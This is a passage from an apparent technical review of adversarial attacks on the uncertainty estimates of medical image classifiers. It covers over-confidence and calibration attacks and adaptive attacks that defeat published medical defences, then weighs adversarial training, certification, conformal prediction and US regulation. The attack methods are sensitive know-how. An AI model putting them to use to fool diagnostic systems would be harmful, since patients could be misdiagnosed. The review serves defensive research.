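Ledda and colleagues removed the need for labels by lowering the uncertainty on every image. They defined both over-confidence and under-confidence attacks but tested only the over-confidence ones. Their attack on CIFAR-10 classifiers used 150 steps of PGD, with budgets from one to eight grey levels, and averaged over 30 sampled predictions at each step.

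They compared an objective that directly minimises the variance of the sampled predictions with the stabilising attack, which raises the average probability of the class the model already predicts. The stabilising attack worked better, because pulling every sample towards the same confident answer lowers both the entropy and the disagreement between samples. Neither attack reduced accuracy.

In a second test, they mixed 600 CIFAR-10 photographs with 900 from CIFAR-100, which has classes the networks had not been trained on. Before the attack, the networks were usually more uncertain about the unfamiliar photographs. As the attack budget for those photographs grew, the networks began to reject the familiar ones first.

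Ledda and colleagues found that deep ensembles were the least robust of the methods they tested and dropout the most, while Galil and El-Yaniv found ensembles more robust than a single network. These findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Neither finding supports relying on an ensemble to protect a referral system, since large enough perturbations defeated ensembles in both studies.

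Another method in the 2023 tests measures uncertainty as the distance between an image's features and the nearest class centre. An attacker can use a single perturbation to push the features towards the wrong centre, which both changes the predicted class and lowers the reported uncertainty.

Ledda and colleagues also extended the attack to segmentation, using a budget of two grey levels on everyday photographs. Minimising the variance left the edges of objects uncertain, probably because the network has to switch labels abruptly there. A stronger attack pushed every pixel towards the most common class, usually the background. This lowered the uncertainty everywhere but also erased the object. On a medical scan, it could erase a tumour's outline and so change the diagnosis. The paper shows only two attacked images, too few to tell how often either attack works.

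### Evidential networks

*Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) appeared a year before Galil and El-Yaniv's paper. It reports attacks on four models that output Dirichlet distributions, as evidential networks do, including the one that Sensoy and colleagues had reported to be relatively robust. The uncertainty attack changes how spread out the distribution is, without requiring the predicted class to stay the same.

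The models had to distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from unfamiliar photographs of house numbers. Sensoy and colleagues' design scored 80.3 out of 100 before the attack. An attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 lowered the score to 45.4 when it made familiar images look unfamiliar, and to 46.5 when it made unfamiliar images look familiar. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, that budget spread evenly would change each pixel by less than one grey level. The other three models also got much worse.

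Uncertainty did not help detect ordinary PGD attacks on the class either. In that test, the same design scored 42.5 to 48.4 at telling attacked images from clean ones, while guessing would score about 50.

### Attacks on calibration

In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) measured how far an attacker could separate a model's confidence from its accuracy without changing any predicted label. Their white-box attacks used PGD, and their black-box attacks used Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. The table shows the black-box results for a ResNet-50 that classified 88.1% of CIFAR-100 photographs correctly.

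| Attack | Average confidence | ECE | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.05 | – |
| Under-confidence | 0.47 | 0.54 | 43 |
| Over-confidence | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.50 | 0.61 | 42 |
| Random confidence | 0.51 | 0.56 | 43 |

The maximum miscalibration attack, like ACE, aims to raise confidence in wrong answers and lower it in right ones. If it succeeded completely, the ECE would be 1 − q/K, where q is the accuracy and K the number of classes. For a two-class radiograph model with 90% accuracy, the ECE would be 0.55. The random attack picks each image's target confidence by chance, so the reported confidences look more natural but are little indication of whether the diagnosis is correct.

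The ECE understates the harm from over-confidence when a model is accurate. On Caltech-101, another photograph collection, the over-confidence attack raised ResNet-50's average confidence from 0.94 to 0.99, while the ECE fell slightly, from 0.035 to 0.028, which counts as better calibration. Yet under such an attack, a hospital that referred cases below a fixed confidence would refer almost none.

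Lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. On CIFAR-100 photographs with starting confidence near 0.90, attacks on ResNet-50 needed an average of 8.5 queries to lower confidence by ten percentage points and 36.5 to raise it to 0.99. This is partly because a small rise in probability near 1 requires a large change in the underlying score. An attacker limited to queries may therefore find it easier to flood radiologists with referrals than to hide errors from them.

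Detectors of adversarial images were less reliable against these attacks. On CIFAR-100, three standard detectors had AUROCs of 0.90 to 1.00 against the ordinary Square Attack, but only 0.52 to 0.78 against its over-confidence version. The over-confidence version of PGD was still fairly easy to detect, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.97.

Recalibration did not solve the problem. Under the maximum miscalibration attack, a CIFAR-100 model with temperature scaling still had an ECE of 0.64. Obadinma and colleagues reduced this to 0.22 with their defence, compression scaling, which moves low confidences into a higher, narrower range. But *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) points out that recalibration cannot improve a ranking if it keeps the scores in the same order. Compression scaling appears to keep that order, so a hospital that refers the 200 least confident films would refer the same 200 with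 or without it.

### The gap in medical imaging

Searches of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no uncertainty attack on radiographs, though one may exist elsewhere. Among the closest medical studies, *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Thyroid Nodule Segmentation in Ultrasound* (2026) attacks the outline of the nodule, not the reported uncertainty. Another, *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models in Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), uses an adversarial search to improve uncertainty estimates. It looks for models that fit the training data but outline the test image differently, and treats their disagreement as a sign of uncertainty.

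Outside medicine, *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) applies the idea to newer models that answer questions about images. It tests whether their confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones when the answers are held fixed.

Testing ACE on radiographs would require few changes to the method, since it needs only a gradient, the labels and a rule for shrinking the perturbation. The attack could work better or worse than it does on photographs. Medical classifiers may be more fragile. However, hospitals would have to decide how to combine the probabilities of several findings into one referral score, and an attack on one finding might leave another uncertain enough to trigger a referral anyway.

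### Does adversarial training protect the uncertainty?

In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) argue that adversarial training also protects uncertainty estimates, even when the model is trained only against attacks that cause misclassification. They measure the uncertainty span, the gap between the highest and lowest entropy an attacker can produce for one image within the perturbation budget.

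Adversarial training should make the highest uncertainties harder for an under-confidence attack to reach. With two classes, entropy is highest at the boundary between them, and adversarial training makes it harder to push images to that boundary.

The second concerns over-confidence. Suppose the true probability of disease for films like this one is z. An ordinary network with unlimited data learns to output z. If an attacker can shift the output by β in either direction, the best output for an adversarially trained network is

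α = z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the network outputs 0.74 instead of 0.90, and the entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.83 bits. An attacker who wants the reported uncertainty to be low therefore has to reduce the entropy by more.

The second part is weaker than it looks, because in the same example the attacker can still raise the output by 0.2, to 0.94, which is more confident than the true probability justifies. A small β protects the network, but the formula takes β as given. The first part is also incomplete, because an attacker can trigger a referral without reaching maximum entropy. The film's uncertainty only has to cross the hospital's threshold.

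Ledda and colleagues tested 15 CIFAR-10 and eight ImageNet classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of adversarially trained models. They attacked 8,000 images from each dataset with 150 steps of PGD, using a budget of eight grey levels for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. The average span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.35 to 2.27 on ImageNet. If the entropies use natural logarithms, the maximums are 2.30 and 6.91, so attackers could move the uncertainty over roughly 15% to 40% of the full range. These figures exclude one CIFAR-10 model with a span of 0.15, which Ledda and colleagues marked as unreliable because its design can hide the gradients that PGD needs.

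Most of the models were under-confident before any attack, as the theory predicts. After the over-confidence attack, only five of the CIFAR-10 models were over-confident on average, none by more than 0.06. On ImageNet, four of the eight models were over-confident on average, by up to 0.28.

However, a small span doesn't mean the uncertainty is useful. A classifier that reported the same uncertainty for every image would have a span of zero, but a hospital couldn't use that uncertainty to decide which films to refer. The CIFAR-10 model with the smallest reliable span classified 86% of unaltered images correctly, but its average confidence was only about 47%.

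A test with unfamiliar images is more informative about ranking. Six of the CIFAR-10 models had to distinguish photographs of familiar classes from photographs of classes they had never seen. Before the attack, their AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.84. When an over-confidence attack changed the unfamiliar images by up to eight grey levels, five models fell to between 0.64 and 0.68, and the sixth fell to 0.35, well below chance. Ledda and colleagues count the results as robust because undefended models had failed completely in their 2023 tests. But the 2024 study did not test undefended models the same way, so it does not show how much of the resistance came from adversarial training. It also measured only entropy from single networks and included no Bayesian models or medical images.

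Experiments by Obadinma and colleagues also give partial support. Ordinary adversarial training lowered ResNet-50's ECE under the maximum miscalibration attack from 0.61 to 0.43 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.40 to 0.08 on Caltech-101, but it also lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 88% to 79%. Training on the calibration attacks themselves protected ResNet-50 less, leaving an ECE of 0.50 on CIFAR-100 and 0.26 on Caltech-101.

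In Galil and El-Yaniv's figures, an adversarially trained EfficientNet withstood white-box ACE better than the ordinary version when the perturbation was small, although they saw no significant gain from the training. With ε = 0.0005, its average error was 14.5%, compared with 29.2% for the ordinary version. With ε = 0.005, the advantage disappeared, at 57.0% compared with 55.3%. The model was trained with AdvProp, which was designed mainly to improve accuracy on ordinary images, so this was not a test of the strongest adversarial training.

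Kopetzki and colleagues found a trade-off between making the right decision on familiar images and on unfamiliar ones. They trained Sensoy and colleagues' design on ordinary adversarial images, then used randomised smoothing, which adds noise to an image many times, to find which decisions they could guarantee. At one noise level, they could guarantee the right decision for 84% of familiar images but only 8% of unfamiliar ones. At a higher noise level, the figures were 2% and 100%. The first model would miss most attempts to pass off the wrong kind of image, and the second would refer nearly every image.

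The strongest reason for caution is Sournac and colleagues' finding that several forms of adversarial training make uncertainty estimates worse at identifying the model's errors. Such training may still leave an attacker less room to change the uncertainty of each image, even if uncertainty is no higher for the model's mistakes than for its correct answers.

Some newer training methods account for uncertainty. Sournac and colleagues train an evidential network on perturbations that change its evidence as much as possible, and penalise the change. They report a better balance between robust accuracy and uncertainty than with earlier adversarial training. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) applies a similar idea to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Three attacks had lowered both CLIP's accuracy and its uncertainty on most of 16 datasets. With the new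 training, the model more consistently ranked attacked images as more uncertain than clean ones. Neither result shows whether an attacker could use ACE on either retrained model to lower the uncertainty of wrong diagnoses below the referral threshold without changing the diagnoses.

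## Which defences hold up, and can robustness be guaranteed?

Most defences proposed for medical classifiers fail once the attacker knows how they work. Adversarial training does better, although it takes far more computation and can lower accuracy on clean images. Several methods can prove that no perturbation up to a stated size will change the classifier's answer. For full-size radiographs, however, these proofs cover only very small perturbations, require heavy added noise, or work only for networks much smaller than hospitals would use.

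### Five medical defences under adaptive attack

In *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) rebuilt five published defences and designed an adaptive attack for each, using the original designers' perturbation budgets. The table shows percentage accuracy on the classification tasks.

| Defence | Images | Clean | Original attack, no defence | Original attack, defended | Adaptive attack, defended |
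|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector of unusual internal activity | Chest radiographs | 95.2 | 0 | 90.4 | 4 |
| Ensemble | Lung CT | 84.7 | 0 | 80.4 | 0 |
| Built-in denoiser | Chest radiographs | 85.5 | 30.1 | 43.2 | 3 |
| Extra layers meant to resist attack | Chest radiographs | 84.6 | 62.3 | 50 | 22.9 |
| Adversarial training plus a detector | Chest radiographs | 79.5 | 0 | 45.4 | 19.4 |
| Adversarial training plus a detector | OCT scans | 99 | 0 | 52.1 | 14.1 |

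The activity detector fits a bell curve to the outputs of the network's last hidden layer on clean films, and flags any film whose outputs fall far from it. Levy and colleagues added the detector to the attack's loss, so that each step both misled the classifier and kept the internal activity looking normal. The detector's exact formula made the search unstable, so they replaced it with the plain distance from the centre of the curve. The resulting films fooled the real detector too. The detectors that Ma and colleagues found almost perfect also relied on internal activity, but were never tested against this kind of attack.

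The ensemble was even easier to break. Levy and colleagues ran one-step FGSM on each network, averaged the perturbations and added the average to the image. Accuracy fell to zero, even though the ensemble had been trained on adversarial images as well. The denoiser's designers had claimed protection only against attackers without the model's weights, so Levy and colleagues attacked their own copies of the network and transferred the results to the target model.

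Levy and colleagues did not reconstruct every defence exactly. For the ensemble and the extra layers, they used standard ResNets in place of the original designs, which performed poorly on their data. Their verdict that all five defences "provide no security" is slightly too strong for adversarial training plus a detector, which kept 14% to 19% accuracy when the undefended network kept none, although that is still too low for clinical use.

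### Signing the image

Levy and colleagues recommend protecting the image instead of the classifier, by tightening network security and using digital signatures. A signature works as follows.

1. The scanner computes a hash of the file, a short code that changes if even one pixel changes.
2. It encrypts the hash with a private key that no other machine has. The result is the signature, which travels with the file.
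3. Before analysing the image, the receiving software computes the hash again, decrypts the signature with the scanner's public key and checks that the two codes match.

DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, already has a field for signatures, and some scanners can create them. The receiving software must check every signature and refuse files without a valid one, because otherwise an attacker could remove the signature.

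A signature would reveal any change made to an image after signing, whether a forged tumour or a change of one grey level. This makes it more useful than any detector in the table against tampering in the archive or the hospital network. It would not help if the attacker controlled the scanner's workstation, stole the key, or altered the image on the analysing computer after the check. It also would not stop a doctor from choosing a misleading camera angle. In the insurance scenario, the clinic seeking payment may own both the camera and the key, so it could sign altered images.

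Routine processing, such as compressing or shrinking an image, changes its hash, so the software has to check the signature on the original file before preparing it for the network. A hospital that signs its images also still needs a classifier that can cope with blur, noise or a new scanner, because signatures don't address those problems.

### Training on attacked images

Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues introduced, solves a problem with two nested parts:

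minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights and δ is the perturbation. For each batch of training images, PGD searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most, and training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The perturbations must be recomputed for each batch because the network's weaknesses change as it learns. With ten PGD steps per image, this takes about eleven times as much computation as standard training.

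PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so adversarial training minimises a loss lower than the true worst case. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that adversarial training therefore guarantees nothing, and that researchers can measure its benefit only with the attacks they know. They also report that the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier reached 74% robust accuracy after training on 300 million generated images. Its developers project a ceiling of about 90%, which would take roughly a billion times as much computation to reach.

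Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, applied adversarial training to a ResNet-50 using 191,027 CheXpert radiographs and a perturbation budget of 0.005, or 1.3 grey levels. Perturbations of a quarter of a grey level or less could mislead the ordinary network, while the adversarially trained network lost only limited performance under attack.

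The loss in performance on clean images depended on the amount of data. AUROC fell significantly on knee MRI and lung CT, where Han and colleagues had only about 900 scans each, and fell less on radiographs. They then gave the network two sets of batch normalisation layers, one for clean images and one for attacked images, and found no significant loss on any of the three datasets. On 22,433 radiographs from a different institution, this network's AUROC closely matched the ordinary network's.

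That external test is the best evidence that clean performance need not fall. The CheXpert comparison is weaker evidence. It used 202 films and counted a difference as significant only at p < 0.001, so it could easily have missed a modest loss.

The claim that robustness did not reduce performance on clean images has a larger problem. *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (2024) notes that a network with separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked images can use only one set at test time, and a hospital does not know which images have been attacked. Han and colleagues' own analysis associates the preserved complexity with the clean layers and the robustness with the adversarial layers. To show that a hospital could have both, they would need to report AUROC on clean and attacked films using the same layers.

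Adversarial training also improved the network's heat maps, which show the pixels that most influenced each answer. Six radiologists rated the maps from 0 (useless) to 5 (pointing clearly to the disease). On radiographs, the average was 0.57 for the ordinary network, 2.20 after adversarial training and 2.69 with the two sets of layers. This fits Finlayson's argument that a fragile network has learned to rely on features with little connection to the disease.

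*Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (Balli, Stendardo and colleagues, 2026) tests adversarial training on a network that judges CT image quality. The network rates from 0 to 3 how confident a human reader would be that a scan of a plastic test object shows a faint insert, and marks the insert's position. Hospitals could use such ratings to find the lowest radiation dose that still gives a readable image. The Carlini–Wagner attack changed 52% of the ratings before adversarial training and 7% afterwards, or 13% if the training also covered attacks on the position. The network's ordinary performance did not fall significantly.

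However, the 7% figure probably overstates the improvement. One-step FGSM still changed about 60% of the network's ratings at a budget of 0.1 after adversarial training, compared with a peak of about 75% before it. The Carlini–Wagner attack has no fixed budget, so a well-tuned version should have succeeded at least as often. It also did worse than FGSM on the undefended network, which suggests that the attack was weak even without the defence. The gain is clearer at budgets up to 0.01, where FGSM had almost no success against the trained network. Balli and colleagues did not test PGD, and their network rated images of a plastic object, which is a very different task from diagnosing patients.

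None of this shows that the trained networks produce useful uncertainty estimates, and in Sournac and colleagues' tests, several forms of adversarial training made these estimates worse.

### Training a distribution of networks

Adv-BNN (Liu, Li, Wu and Hsieh, 2019) combines adversarial training with variational inference. It attacks each training batch as in standard adversarial training, but learns a distribution over weights instead of a single set of weights.

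*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* treats the attack as uncertain too. Ordinary adversarial training assumes that the attacker always uses the worst perturbation PGD can find. The framework instead assumes a probability distribution over attacked versions x′ of each image, and replaces the usual probability of the label with an average over them:

p(y | x, θ) = average over x′ of p(y | x′, θ)

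If the distribution contains only one attack and the model only one setting of the weights, this reduces to ordinary adversarial training. The paper tests several distributions on MNIST, with an ℓ2 budget of 2. That budget, spread evenly over a 28 by 28 image with pixels from 0 to 1, changes each pixel by about 18 grey levels. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training of the BNN | No attack | PGD | PGD+ |
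|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 96 | 6 | 53 |
| Standard adversarial training | 87 | 14 | 60 |
| One-step attacks with random noise added | 96 | 67 | 84 |
| Mixture of several attacks | 97 | 70 | 87 |
| Attacks from a second neural network | 96 | 60 | 83 |

The models in the lower four rows all trained on attacked images, but the three that trained on randomised or learned attacks were far more robust than the standard one. The comparison somewhat overstates their advantage. The standard model trained on one-step attacks, which are weaker than the many-step PGD that Mądry and colleagues recommended, and the mixture included PGD and PGD+, the attacks used in the test. The result in the last row is more impressive, because that model was not trained for any particular attack.

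The paper also tested referral. It mixed digits with images of clothing, attacked the digits to make them look uncertain and the clothing to make it look familiar, and then discarded the most uncertain half of the images. The models trained on the mixture and on the second network's attacks were the most accurate at every attack strength. This is encouraging because few defences have been tested against attacks on uncertainty estimates, but the test would need repeating on radiographs.

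Averaging over likely attacks also leaves a model vulnerable in principle, because a real attacker can search for a perturbation that has low probability under the assumed distribution. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* derives formal guarantees for a robust posterior, but only for linear regression.

### Proving that an answer cannot change

A failed attack does not show that a classifier is robust, because a stronger attack might succeed. A certificate removes this doubt by guaranteeing that no perturbation within a given radius of an image can change the predicted class. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy at that radius.

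Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate guarantees a stable prediction, not a correct one. If a classifier has confidently missed a tumour, the certificate guarantees that it will also miss the tumour throughout the certified region. Exact checking is impractical for large networks because the problem is NP-complete for the most common type of network. Practical methods instead compute a radius that is safe but may be much smaller than the true one.

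Randomised smoothing works with any classifier. It makes many copies of the image, adds different random Gaussian noise to each, and takes a vote among the classifier's answers. A small perturbation can change the result only slightly, because the noisy copies of two similar images look much alike. If the top class gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up gets p_B, the certified ℓ2 radius is

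r = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25 and a vote of 90% to 10%, the radius is 0.32.

On a 224 by 224 greyscale film, changing every pixel by one grey level gives an ℓ2 norm of 224/255, or 0.88, so a radius of 0.32 covers a change of only about a third of a grey level per pixel. The next table shows how one-sided the vote must be to guarantee a two-class answer against a change of one grey level in every pixel.

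| Noise σ, with pixels from 0 to 1 | Share of votes needed |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 99.98% |
| 0.5 | 96% |
| 1 | 81% |

Noise with σ = 1 has a standard deviation as large as the whole range from black to white, and would hide most signs of disease. With lighter noise, nearly all the votes must agree, and it takes many votes to establish that they do. To be 99.9% sure that the true share of agreeing votes is above 99.98%, the software must classify more than 31,000 noisy copies of one film and get the same answer every time. The guarantee still has a small chance of being wrong, because it rests on a sample of votes. Developers usually also have to train the classifier on noisy images, or it will perform poorly on the copies.

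Lipschitz-bounded networks avoid the voting. A Lipschitz constant L is the most that a network's scores can change per unit of change in the image, wherever the image lies. If the top score exceeds the runner-up by a margin M, the certified ℓ2 radius is

r = M / (L√2)

and one pass through the network is enough to calculate it. For an ordinary network, a safe estimate of L is usually so large that the radius is close to zero. Designers therefore build every layer so that it cannot enlarge a change, which keeps L at or below 1, and train the network to produce large margins.

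Brau and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-56 with a Lipschitz-bounded network on one CIFAR-10 photograph. The ResNet's margin was 10.2, but it vanished within a distance of about 0.07. The bounded network's margin fell slowly enough to certify a radius of 0.24, which is about one grey level if spread evenly over the photograph's pixels and colours. Researchers have begun to use Lipschitz-bounded networks to outline structures in medical images. Vision transformers are harder to certify because their attention step has no overall Lipschitz constant, and nobody has yet certified one at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

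A robustness guarantee can fail because of errors in the software, even when the theorem behind it is sound. Brau and colleagues cite a check of one well-known certifier that found exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that radius.

### Certifying a Bayesian neural network

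Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, set out two guarantees for a BNN. Probabilistic robustness is the share of the posterior made up of networks that each stay within the safe outputs S for every image x in the permitted region T:

P_safe = Prob over w of [ f(x, w) is in S for every x in T ]

Decision robustness concerns the answer that a patient would actually get. It requires the averaged prediction to keep the right class throughout T.

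To calculate either, Wicker and colleagues draw sample networks from the posterior and put a small box around each one's weights. They then pass ranges of values through the network instead of single numbers. If a pixel lies between 0.5 and 0.6 and its weight between −1 and 2, their product lies between −0.6 and 1.2. Repeating this layer by layer gives the lowest and highest possible output for every image in T and every network in the box.

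For decision robustness, the averaged probability of the correct class is at least

Σᵢ P(Jᵢ) × (lowest probability in box Jᵢ)

where P(Jᵢ) is the posterior probability of the box. Networks outside the boxes count as giving the correct class a probability of zero. If the boxes contain 90% of the posterior and the lowest probability in each is 0.8, the guaranteed average is 0.72.

On MNIST, a BNN with a single hidden layer of 128 units was robust on average up to a budget of 0.075 per pixel, and each image took about 25 seconds. The hardest test used small colour pictures of two kinds of traffic sign and a network with 471,000 weights. At a budget of 2/255, Wicker and colleagues certified 53.8% of 250 images as correct, at 34 seconds each. They could not certify any images without special training, which cut the network's accuracy from 98% to 72%.

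The method can also certify uncertainty, which a referral system needs. For 398 of 400 images of random noise, Wicker and colleagues certified that no perturbation within the budget could raise the probability of either traffic sign class above 0.55. They did the same for eight of ten nonsense traffic signs. No other method discussed so far offers a proof that an attacker cannot make a doubtful image look certain.

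These figures need checking, though. The traffic sign test used three boxes, each extending three standard deviations either side of a sampled weight. Even if a box were centred on the average weights, each weight would have a 99.7% chance of falling inside its range, so the chance that all 471,000 independent weights do is practically zero. By the paper's formula, three such boxes should contain almost none of the posterior and so provide almost no guarantee. Perhaps the code defines the boxes differently from the text. The problem doesn't arise for HMC, where the BNN is a finite list of networks and each box can shrink to a single point.

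Scale is the other obstacle. A DenseNet-121 for radiographs has about 15 times as many weights as the traffic sign network, and a 224 by 224 radiograph has 21 times as many inputs. Wicker and colleagues report that the number of samples needed grows with the square of the number of hidden units, and that the bounds loosen as networks get wider and deeper.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a different kind of guarantee. It returns a set of labels for each patient, and these sets will contain the right label for a chosen share of patients, say 90%. It works with any classifier, however badly calibrated.

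1. Set aside films with known diagnoses that played no part in training, for example 99 of them.
2. Give each film a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label. A high score means that the classifier did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold q. In general, for n films and a permitted error rate α, the rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
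4. For a new film, include every label whose score would be at or below q.

Suppose q is 0.7, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.3 to be included in the set. A film with probabilities of 0.95 for pneumonia and 0.05 for normal gets the set {pneumonia}. A film with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 gets both labels, and the hospital would send it to a radiologist.

If the new film comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. The method takes very little computation because it needs only a sort and one ordinary prediction per film.

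The 90% target is an average over all patients. If one patient in ten has the disease, the sets could leave out the correct label for every sick patient and still meet it. Developers can prevent this by calculating a separate threshold for each diagnosis, if they have enough examples of each.

An attack breaks the guarantee because an attacked film no longer comes from the same distribution as the calibration films. If the attacker lowers the correct label's probability to 0.01, the prediction set will omit that label. Calibrating on attacked films restores the guarantee only against attackers who use the same procedure.

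Attack-resistant versions raise the threshold to allow for the worst the attacker can do within a budget. Randomised smoothing offers a way to calculate this. After averaging a score between 0 and 1 over noisy copies, an ℓ2 perturbation of size ε can move it by at most ε/σ on the bell-curve scale, a property that Brau and colleagues set out. The new threshold is therefore

q′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ε/σ)

where Φ turns standard deviations back into a probability. The software has to calculate the original q from smoothed scores too, and allow for error from using a limited number of copies. With q = 0.7 and a budget equal to σ, the new threshold is 0.94, so a label needs a probability of only 0.06 to enter the set.

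For a one-grey-level attack on a 224 by 224 film with σ = 0.25, a label would need a probability of only about 0.00003 to be included in the set. Nearly every set would contain both diagnoses, so the guarantee would still hold but the system would refer almost every patient. The guarantee also doesn't limit the size of the sets, so an attacker could still overload the radiologists with referrals.

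### A certificate for calibration

The guarantees above mostly concern labels. Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, try to bound how badly an attack can disturb a classifier's calibration. Their method sorts films into bins by confidence, as for the expected calibration error, and limits the gap between accuracy A and average confidence P in bin k under any perturbation δ with an ℓ2 norm of at most R:

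|Aₖ(δ) − Pₖ(δ)| ≤ Calₖ + √(ln(2/α) / 2mₖ) + LₖR

Calₖ is the calibration error on clean images. The square-root term comes from Hoeffding's inequality and allows for sampling error, where mₖ is the number of images in the bin and α = 0.05. With 200 images it is 0.096. LₖR allows for how far the attack can move the confidence. Lₖ is the steepest gradient of the confidence among the bin's images, excluding those so close to the edge of the bin that an attack might push them out of it.

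The method requires no retraining and only one gradient per image. Fillioux and colleagues tested it on 11 medical tasks from the MedMNIST collection, using three sizes of vision transformer and a ResNet-18. They set R to 0.1 and used four attacks, including FGSM and PGD, plus random noise. On the eight tasks where the test images resembled the validation images, the measured error stayed within the bound in 90% to 99% of bins, compared with between a third and a half of bins for two simpler methods.

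A loose bound can easily achieve high coverage, since a bound of 1 would never fail. For the two smaller transformers, the average gap between the bound and the measured error was 0.32 to 0.50. A hospital would learn very little from a bound of 0.5 in a bin with an actual error of 0.1.

Coverage was much lower on the three tasks with shifted data. For ResNet-18, it ranged from 57% under random noise to 23% under PGD, about the same as for the simpler methods. The transformers reached 93% at best. Fillioux and colleagues expected a drop because their formula assumes that new images come from the same source as the old ones. A hospital that changes its scanner would break that assumption.

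More seriously, the formula does not prove robustness, even on familiar data. A gradient measures the slope at one point, whereas a Lipschitz constant must be at least as large as the steepest slope anywhere in the region. Fillioux and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is a first-order approximation, but still call the result a certificate.

The ResNet-56 in Brau and colleagues' example shows how wrong the approximation can be. If only two classes mattered and the margin fell at a steady rate, a margin of 10.2 would mean a confidence of 0.99996, where the softmax curve is almost flat. The gradient allowance for R = 0.1 would then be about 0.0005. But the margin reaches zero at a distance of 0.07, where the confidence is 0.5, and a slightly larger perturbation changes the label.

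The sampling allowance has a separate flaw, which is that Fillioux and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality to bound the difference between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack. The inequality only bounds how far the average of a random sample is likely to fall from the true average for the same kind of data. An attacker causes the difference in accuracy on purpose, so a larger sample would not reduce it.

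If a classifier with several classes gives its top two classes probabilities of 0.45 and 0.44 on each of the 200 images in a bin, and 45% of its answers are right, it is perfectly calibrated on that bin. A tiny perturbation can swap the top two classes on every image it got right. Accuracy then falls to zero while confidence barely changes, so the calibration error rises to about 0.45. With a gradient allowance of 0.02, the formula gives a limit of 0.116.

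A true Lipschitz bound would prevent this for very confident images, because the label cannot change until confidence falls to 0.5 or below. It would not help in the uncertain bins, which matter most for referral. The reported coverage is therefore best read as how often the formula held against five particular perturbations, none of which targeted calibration, unlike Obadinma and colleagues' attacks.

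The radius is also very small. Fillioux and colleagues do not state the image size or pixel scale, so the table is based on the assumption that the images are greyscale, pixel values range from 0 to 1, and the perturbation is spread evenly across the pixels.

| Image size | Change per pixel at R = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 28 by 28, the original MedMNIST size | 0.9 grey levels |
| 224 by 224, a common size for vision transformers | 0.11 grey levels |

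An attacker could instead concentrate the whole perturbation in a single pixel, changing it by about 25 grey levels. But at the larger size, the radius would not cover even the change of 0.3 grey levels per pixel with which Ma and colleagues defeated their chest radiograph classifier, because that change has an ℓ2 norm of up to 0.26 across the whole image.

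## What do regulators and standards require today?

No law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom appears to require proof that an imaging classifier keeps a stated accuracy under a stated attack. As of December 2026, US law sets general security requirements for connected devices, and an EU law that explicitly covers adversarial examples will apply to medical devices from August 2028. More detailed advice exists, including a suggestion from the US regulator to use adversarial training, but manufacturers may take another approach. They also choose the attack to test against, the perturbation budget and the pass mark.

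### The US duty to secure devices

The binding US rule is section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added at the end of 2022. It covers any "cyber device", meaning one that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this broadly, and its *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) counts even a USB port as an ability to connect. A classifier that fetches radiographs from a hospital archive would almost certainly qualify.

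The manufacturer must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, a list of the software's components, and evidence of processes that provide "reasonable assurance" of security. It must also supply patches for known unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle and, as soon as possible, for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks. The statute does not mention adversarial perturbations, but it lets the FDA add further requirements by regulation.

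It is unclear how the patching duty applies to a classifier. Nearly every undefended network has adversarial perturbations, so a manufacturer could hardly treat each perturbation as a separate bug. To remove the weakness, the manufacturer would have to retrain the network and then show that the new version still diagnoses patients correctly.

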